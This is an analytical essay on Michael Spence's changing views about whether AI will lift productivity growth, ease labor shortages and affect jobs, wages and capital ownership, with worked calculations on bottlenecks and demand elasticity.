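A modest improvement across the whole economy can be worth as much as an unlimited one in half of it. Jones shows that when a group of tasks accounts for a share s of output, an unlimited supply of them multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s). In slides for a talk in May, he pointed out that unlimited free software would make the US only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of its economy.

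The extra 1.3 points of annual growth that Spence hopes for would raise output by about 14 percent over ten years. By the same formula, AI would have to provide an unlimited supply of tasks that make up at least 12 percent of output for that gain to be possible. If AI affects 4.6 percent of output, as Acemoglu estimates, the gain cannot exceed 4.8 percent however good the models become. The limit rises to 43 percent if AI affects 30 percent of output, as Aghion and Bunel estimate. The recovery Spence wants is therefore possible despite weak links, but only if AI spreads well beyond the few sectors that adopt it first.

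These ceilings are based on a fixed B, so they are too low if workers can change jobs. In the example above, suppose half the workforce does each kind of task. If AI takes over the first kind completely and all of those workers become as good at the second as the people already doing it, B doubles and total output reaches 4 instead of 2. Moves like the one from banking to nursing homes are therefore the best way to fix the mismatch between AI and the shortages. But few people can move from an office to a hospital ward without long retraining, and many would not accept the pay.

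Weak links include more than worker shortages. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, adds that AI cannot create land or natural resources and that slow organizational and political change can also hold back output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a more detailed model to US data since 1950. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy develop like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates are very rough, because the paper is a preliminary draft and its historical record of which tasks were automated comes from asking ChatGPT, a step Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic". Other economists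 get faster results. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, Davidson and colleagues found that runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

### Adoption and productivity in 2026

AI adoption looks much like the uneven pattern Spence warned about. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), but more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, and 16 percent used it daily.

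Many companies have yet to profit from generative AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. AI could still have raised productivity, since competition may force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Lower prices would support Spence's argument, but with US inflation at 3.8 percent, there is little sign of them.

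US productivity growth has been respectable. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the past two years, but still above Syverson's figure of 1.5 percent for the 2010s.

AI could explain the whole difference only on generous assumptions. If the 16 percent of employees who use AI daily all became 15 percent more productive, the average gain in the customer-service study, output per hour would be 2.4 percent higher, or about 0.6 points a year over the four years since ChatGPT came out. But most daily users probably rely on AI for only part of their work, and Carollo and colleagues date most of the pickup to before generative AI. The calculation also leaves out occasional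 users and software that completes whole tasks without an employee, which would raise the estimate. AI's contribution is probably above zero and well below 0.6 points a year.

Part of the recent productivity growth may also reflect a busy economy, in which firms work people and machines harder. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes this effect. By that measure, labor productivity grew 0.2 percent over the year to late 2025, while the headline figure for the fourth quarter was an annual rate of 1.8 percent. The two figures cover different periods, so the adjustment may not account for the whole gap.

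Christopher Pissarides, who won the Nobel prize in 2010 for work on labor markets, doubts that a surge will come. In The Star's *AI won’t bring back era of rapid growth, says Nobel Prize winner* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, he said there was little sign so far that AI had boosted productivity. He estimated that AI would leave up to 40 percent of US and British jobs largely unaffected, including jobs in nursing and hospitality. He did not expect a boom like the one computers brought in the 1980s and 1990s.

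Productivity growth could still rise by Spence's 1.3 points a year even if Pissarides's 40 percent of jobs gain nothing. If all jobs contribute equally to output, the other 60 percent would need about 2.2 extra points a year. Gains of that size have happened before. By Spence's figures, productivity in the tradable sectors grew 3 points a year faster in 1998–2007 than in the 2010s. But those sectors employ relatively few people, and AI would have to produce nearly as large a gain across more than half of the workforce. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is more hopeful than Pissarides. He said AI "may well ride to the rescue" of growth, though he also expects it to take time.

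### Benefits that GDP may miss

Spence also told Khanna in June 2026 that the benefits might not appear in national income statistics for years, because the statistics leave out free services and miss many improvements in quality. In his example, patients may get better care and doctors may play more golf, but no data will prove that anything important has happened.

The argument is stronger for some products than for others. Khanna's article uses computers as an example, claiming that economic data treat every $1,500 machine as the same. This is wrong for the United States, where statisticians have adjusted computer prices for quality since the 1980s. Health care and education are better examples. Statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide, so GDP doesn't rise when a school teaches better on the same budget.

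The example of doctors who use the time they save to play golf is less convincing. If they treat the same patients in fewer hours, GDP does not change, but output per hour, which Spence's 2024 forecast was about, rises. Using the saved time for golf also does not ease a country's shortage of doctors.

Measurement problems can hide a productivity surge only if they are getting worse. If statistics miss half a point of growth every year, both before and after AI arrives, they will still show the full surge. Spence may be right that AI will increase the amount of growth they miss, since many of its benefits are improvements in quality. But he has not estimated by how much, which makes his forecast hard to test. If productivity growth is still weak in 2030, he could say that AI failed to spread, that the long run has not yet arrived, or that the gains exist but can't be measured.

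Unmeasured gains would also solve fewer of the problems Spence began with. Better diagnoses are valuable, but they do not bring in tax revenue to pay down public debt, and central banks set interest rates based on measured inflation.

### Policies for diffusion, and overinvestment

Spence thinks governments have concentrated too much on preventing misuse of AI and too little on spreading its benefits. In the IMF article, he called for policies to make AI accessible to lagging sectors and small firms, retraining for workers whose jobs change, and effective competition policy. He did not want governments to pick national champions. He also wanted more researchers to have access to large computing systems, since private companies own most of them and can outbid universities for talent.

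These proposals are mostly aims, with few details on cost or method. Computing power for researchers could produce better tools, but it would not help a hotel or a building firm use them. Retraining and help for small firms would address the problem he describes more directly. He has acknowledged that much remains to be worked out. At the May 2026 forum, he praised China's latest five-year plan and Singapore's new National AI Council, and said that stating the intention and assigning talented people to it was very important "even if we don't know how to do it yet" (Tan).

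Spence worries that too little is going into diffusion, but at the same event he said American technology companies were "almost for sure" overinvesting in AI itself. Meta alone planned to invest up to $135 billion in 2026, nearly double what it spent in 2025. In his view, each company would rather spend too much than too little because none wants to finish third. When Khanna asked whether this was a bubble, Spence answered "a little bit" and said it could deflate after a major security incident or if AI developers' revenue grew too slowly.

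The second of those risks follows from his own view of diffusion. AI developers need paying customers soon to justify their spending, and he expects most businesses to take years to become good customers. A fall in valuations need not hurt the sectors he worries about, because data centers with spare capacity would have to cut their prices. But their chips become outdated within a few years, so hospitals and builders would get much use out of them only if they adopted AI faster than he expects.

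## How Spence's view of jobs and ownership changed

In 2023, Spence expected AI to change most jobs but eliminate few. He and Manyika wrote in Foreign Affairs that large-scale unemployment was unlikely, partly because many sectors were short of workers. They cited estimates that about 10 percent of occupations would decline because AI could do almost all of their tasks. In about two-thirds of occupations, AI would help with roughly a third of the tasks and people would keep their jobs. They expected the economy to gain more jobs than it lost over the next decade or more.

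Spence thought the best use of generative AI was augmentation, which makes a worker more productive, rather than automation, which replaces the worker in a task. In his August 2023 column for Project Syndicate, he wrote that AI models make mistakes and invent things, so prudent employers were unlikely to leave people out any time soon. That reason weakens as the models become more reliable.

Manyika and Spence thought AI could lower wages and even cut jobs in call centers, and they suggested income support for the workers affected. Their main evidence that AI helps workers was the customer-service study, which covered one of the few occupations where they thought AI might harm workers.

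### The Turing Trap

Spence did not think the market would choose augmentation on its own, for a reason he took from Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-service study. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether its answers could pass for a human's. Developers still tend to measure AI against human performance, so a system that beats the average person seems like a replacement for them. In the 2023 interview that Financial Nigeria reprinted, Spence called this bias toward automation a mistake.

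In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that researchers, companies and governments all have too much reason to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Companies find it easier to put a machine into an existing process than to redesign it, and labor is the largest cost for most of them. Governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, and a company with no employees paid no payroll tax.

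Brynjolfsson calls the result a trap because workers who are no longer needed lose bargaining power with employers and in politics, and so cannot claim a share of the gains. He also argues that automation creates less value than augmentation. If the ancient Greeks had automated herding, pottery and cart repair, they would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine, because most growth since then has come from new goods and services.

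Spence fears that automation would make his remedy less effective because firms would cut labor without raising output. But displaced workers can add to output elsewhere, so the loss of bargaining power is the stronger reason to worry. Manyika and Spence also warned that workers who fear replacement will resist AI, which would slow its spread.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb object in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automation and augmentation are hard to separate, because the same technology can substitute for one person's skills and complement another's. An example in the Foreign Affairs article illustrates their point. London taxi drivers used to spend months or years learning the streets, and navigation apps narrowed the gap between veterans and newcomers. The apps augmented the newcomers by automating the skill that had set the veterans apart.

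Spence (2022), in *Automation, Augmentation, Value Creation & the Distribution of Income & Wealth*, had already accepted much of this. He called automation and augmentation "flip sides of the same coin" and noted that a machine can eliminate one worker's job while making the factory as a whole more productive. A policy that favors augmentation therefore has to specify whose work it aims to improve.

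### Centaur evaluations

In his July column *Can AI Deliver Broad-Based Prosperity?*, Spence (2025) endorsed a more specific proposal for avoiding the trap, "centaur evaluations", which test people and AI working together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) had proposed them in the conference paper *Position* because most tests measure AI systems alone, and developers build systems to score well on those tests. For example, a standard test might score a model on 100 medical diagnoses, while a centaur evaluation would score doctors who use the model. In the centaur evaluation, a model that clearly explained why a diagnosis was uncertain could beat one that was slightly more accurate but harder to check.

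Kulveit, Leech and colleagues made a similar case at the same conference in 2026. But the idea is at an early stage. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's evaluations are in preparation, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Centaur Benchmarks*. Tests with people also cost more and take longer than automatic ones. And an employer can still use a model that did well alongside doctors to replace some of them, so better tests would need to be combined with changes to taxes and other incentives. In his column, Spence called for public research funding and incentives for private developers that favor augmentation.

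### Why higher productivity need not cut jobs

On jobs, Spence mainly argues that pessimists wrongly assume output will stay the same. At the forum in May 2026, he said that when he asks people what a productivity surge in software engineering would do, they automatically answer that companies would need fewer engineers (Tan). They forget that customers may buy more software if it becomes cheaper.

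Suppose that productivity in a sector rises by a factor A and that prices fall in proportion, to 1/A of their old level. If the price elasticity of demand is e, purchases rise by a factor of A to the power e. Each worker now produces A times as much, so the number of workers the sector needs changes by

A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

If A is 1.25, prices fall by 20 percent and the results are as follows.

| Price elasticity of demand | Output | Employment |
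|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed output) | no change | −20% |
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +25% | no change |
| 1.5 | +40% | +12% |

Fixed output is the worst case in the table, so Spence is right that forecasts based on it exaggerate the job losses. But employment still falls whenever the elasticity of demand is below 1. Manyika and Spence blurred the difference between fixed and inelastic demand in 2023, when they said the pessimists assumed demand was "fixed, or inelastic".

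The formula depends on three assumptions. The first is that companies pass the whole saving on to customers. If prices fall by only 10 percent, a sector with an elasticity of 1.5 loses about 6 percent of its jobs instead of gaining 12 percent, and it needs an elasticity of about 2.1 to avoid a loss. Prices could fall by this smaller amount because competition is weak, or because labor is only about half of the sector's costs.

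It also assumes that elasticity stays constant. A family that could never afford a lawyer may pay for a will once wills are cheap, but it won't keep buying more as the price falls further.

Finally, the table leaves out changes in income. If pay rises across the economy, people buy more at any given price, and employment is higher than the table suggests. The effect is smaller if most of the gains go to wealthy shareholders, who save more of their income. Spence made this point in his 2022 essay, and it means his optimism about jobs depends partly on who owns the capital.

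A sector that sheds jobs also leaves its customers with money to spend elsewhere. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and prices fall 20 percent, customers buy 12 percent more of the sector's output but spend 11 percent less on it. If they spend the savings on things that take as much labor to produce, other sectors gain about as many jobs as this one loses.

Economists lack the data to say which sectors have an elasticity above 1. In podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), one of the guests said that nobody knows consumers' demand elasticities or properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing. Spence's argument shows why a list of tasks that AI can do is not enough to predict job losses, and without the elasticities it is not enough to predict job gains either.

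### What the July 2025 column added

In the July 2025 column, Spence stated the threshold correctly, writing that a sector with an elasticity below 1 will lose jobs. He expected sectors with higher elasticities to add jobs, but he was more worried than before about how workers would move between sectors. When earlier software automated routine work and manufacturing moved abroad, many middle-class workers had to take less productive, lower-paid jobs. He also saw a real risk that for a time more people would be looking for work than employers needed, which would weaken workers' bargaining power.

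Moves to less productive jobs would also reduce the gain in supply that Spence hopes for. Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit, and again let A be 1.25 and elasticity be 0.5. About 89 workers keep their jobs and produce 112 units. If the other 11 find work that is equally productive at the old prices, total output rises by 22 percent. If their new jobs are half as productive, it rises by 17 percent.

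Spence called for governments to create demand for labor, as they did after the Great Depression. He proposed rebuilding America's long-neglected infrastructure, which would provide good jobs.

This proposal fits poorly with his diagnosis. If the economy is short of supply and builders cannot find workers, a large construction program will mostly raise construction prices until it has trained more workers. Displaced office workers are also unlikely to become builders quickly. He had made a similar proposal in *New World Order* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Spence 2014), when by his own account demand still constrained growth. Better roads and power grids would eventually increase supply, so the proposal makes more sense as a long-term investment than as support for displaced workers.

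### Jobs and capital in the 2026 interviews

By May 2026, Spence no longer offered a forecast for total employment. When asked whether there would be enough jobs, he said "Nobody knows", though he was sure there would be a lot of disruption (Tan). He expected a more complicated pattern than in earlier waves of automation, because AI sometimes replaced highly expert work and sometimes work that needed little expertise. He had seen many cases of excessive automation, but thought companies would learn from them and settle on something sensible.

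In June, he told Khanna that adding up the tasks AI can replace is worth doing as long as the analysis does not stop there. He was more worried about wealth, because he expects AI to make the economy more capital-intensive and shift income from people who work to people who own shares and other assets. The richest 10 percent of Americans already hold about two-thirds of the country's net worth, and the poorer half holds about 2.5 percent.

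Spence said a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might not be a bad idea but was "certainly not the solution". It would guarantee a minimum income, but leave most people at that minimum while a few captured the returns on capital. He suggested that governments could claim part of those returns and redistribute them, or open an account for each child at birth, invested in something like an index fund, which holds shares in companies across the market.

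He gave no figures for the accounts, but a rough calculation shows that large ones would be expensive. If an account earns 5 percent a year after inflation, a deposit of about $46,000 at birth would grow to about $200,000 by age 30, enough to pay $10,000 a year from then on. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so an account for every child would cost roughly $170 billion annually. The accounts would also do nothing for adults who lose their jobs in the next few years. A basic income or a direct share of capital returns would help them much sooner.

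The proposal is no longer unusual among economists. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes changes to how capital is taxed and owned among possible responses to AI.

### What Spence reversed

Spence has retreated most clearly on total employment. In 2023, he expected it to change little, but in 2026 he said nobody could know how it would change. He has not predicted mass unemployment, and his argument about elasticity has not changed. In July 2026, he signed a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*. The statement warned of possible "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards, according to KSAT's *Hundreds of economists say we must act now on AI's economic impact* (2026). It also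 called for AI that complements people, as Spence had in 2023.

His concern about inequality is much older. In 2014, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, including Spence, expected inequality to keep growing without further intervention, and in his 2022 essay he wrote that income was already moving toward capital and the wealthy. Manyika and Spence named wider economic disparities as the most likely danger from AI. In the 2026 interviews, Spence discusses this concern at greater length and adds a new remedy. In 2014, he and his co-authors had relied on public services such as education, health care and retirement security.

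Spence seems to have changed his mind about which owners will gain. The 2014 essay predicted that cheap software and robots would hurt owners of ordinary capital as well as workers, and that most of the rewards would go to people with new ideas. He now wants everyone to own a share of the stock market because he expects capital to do well. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because he told the May forum that intangible assets such as software and data now make up most of the stock market's value. But an index fund would still miss the gains that founders and early investors make before a company goes public.

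### Hiring and labor's share of income

The clearest sign that AI may be reducing hiring comes from young workers. In August 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of AI and employment, found no widespread displacement, but the employment gap it associates with AI had widened to 19 percent among young workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. AI may well explain part of this gap, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. If so, it is awkward for Spence, whose favorite study found that novices gained the most from AI, because a company may need fewer beginners when each one is more productive.

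Other economists see little replacement of workers so far. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl concluded in 2026 that the evidence is more consistent with AI making workers more productive than with AI replacing them on a large scale, according to the blog post *Maybe AI is Not Such a Big Job Killer* (2026).

National job totals are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that employers added just 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, even though the economy kept growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity. But companies also add few jobs when few new workers are available, and the job total alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

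Labor's share of income has fallen, as Spence feared. According to Briefly's *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, employees' pay and benefits fell from 58 percent of gross domestic income (the total income the economy generates) in 1980 to 51.4 percent in a recent third quarter. The share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent over the same period.

However, AI is only one possible cause. Briefly also blames weaker unions and globalization, and much of the decline came before generative AI. By a different measure, cited in the 2014 essay, labor's share had already fallen from an average of 64.3 percent in 1947–2000 to 57.8 percent in 2010. The AI boom may be adding to the decline without replacing workers, because profits at companies that sell chips and computing power can grow much faster than their payrolls. That part of the decline could reverse if the overinvestment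 Spence suspects ends.

### Whether the economy still needs the remedy

In 2023, Spence used the labor shortage both to explain why the world needed AI and to argue that AI was unlikely to cause mass unemployment. Both arguments are weaker in 2026 because there is little sign of a general labor shortage in the United States.

His best reply is that vacancies rise and fall with the economy, while populations will keep aging for decades. Manyika and Spence noted that the workforce was already shrinking in China, Italy, Japan and South Korea, so a weak year for American hiring is a poor guide to the world's supply of labor. Countries also need higher productivity for other reasons, such as paying for pensions, public debt and the energy transition. High inflation alongside slow hiring even fits his diagnosis if the economy is short of energy, chips or imported goods.

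This is a good defense of the need for productivity growth, but it does not restore his earlier confidence about jobs. A shortage of nurses in 2035 will not help a graduate who cannot find office work in 2026, unless the graduate retrains and hospitals pay enough to attract new staff. Spence originally also expected scarce workers to win higher pay. If AI makes office workers plentiful before aging makes them scarce, companies could get the extra output he hoped for while their employees lose the bargaining power that would have earned them a share of it.
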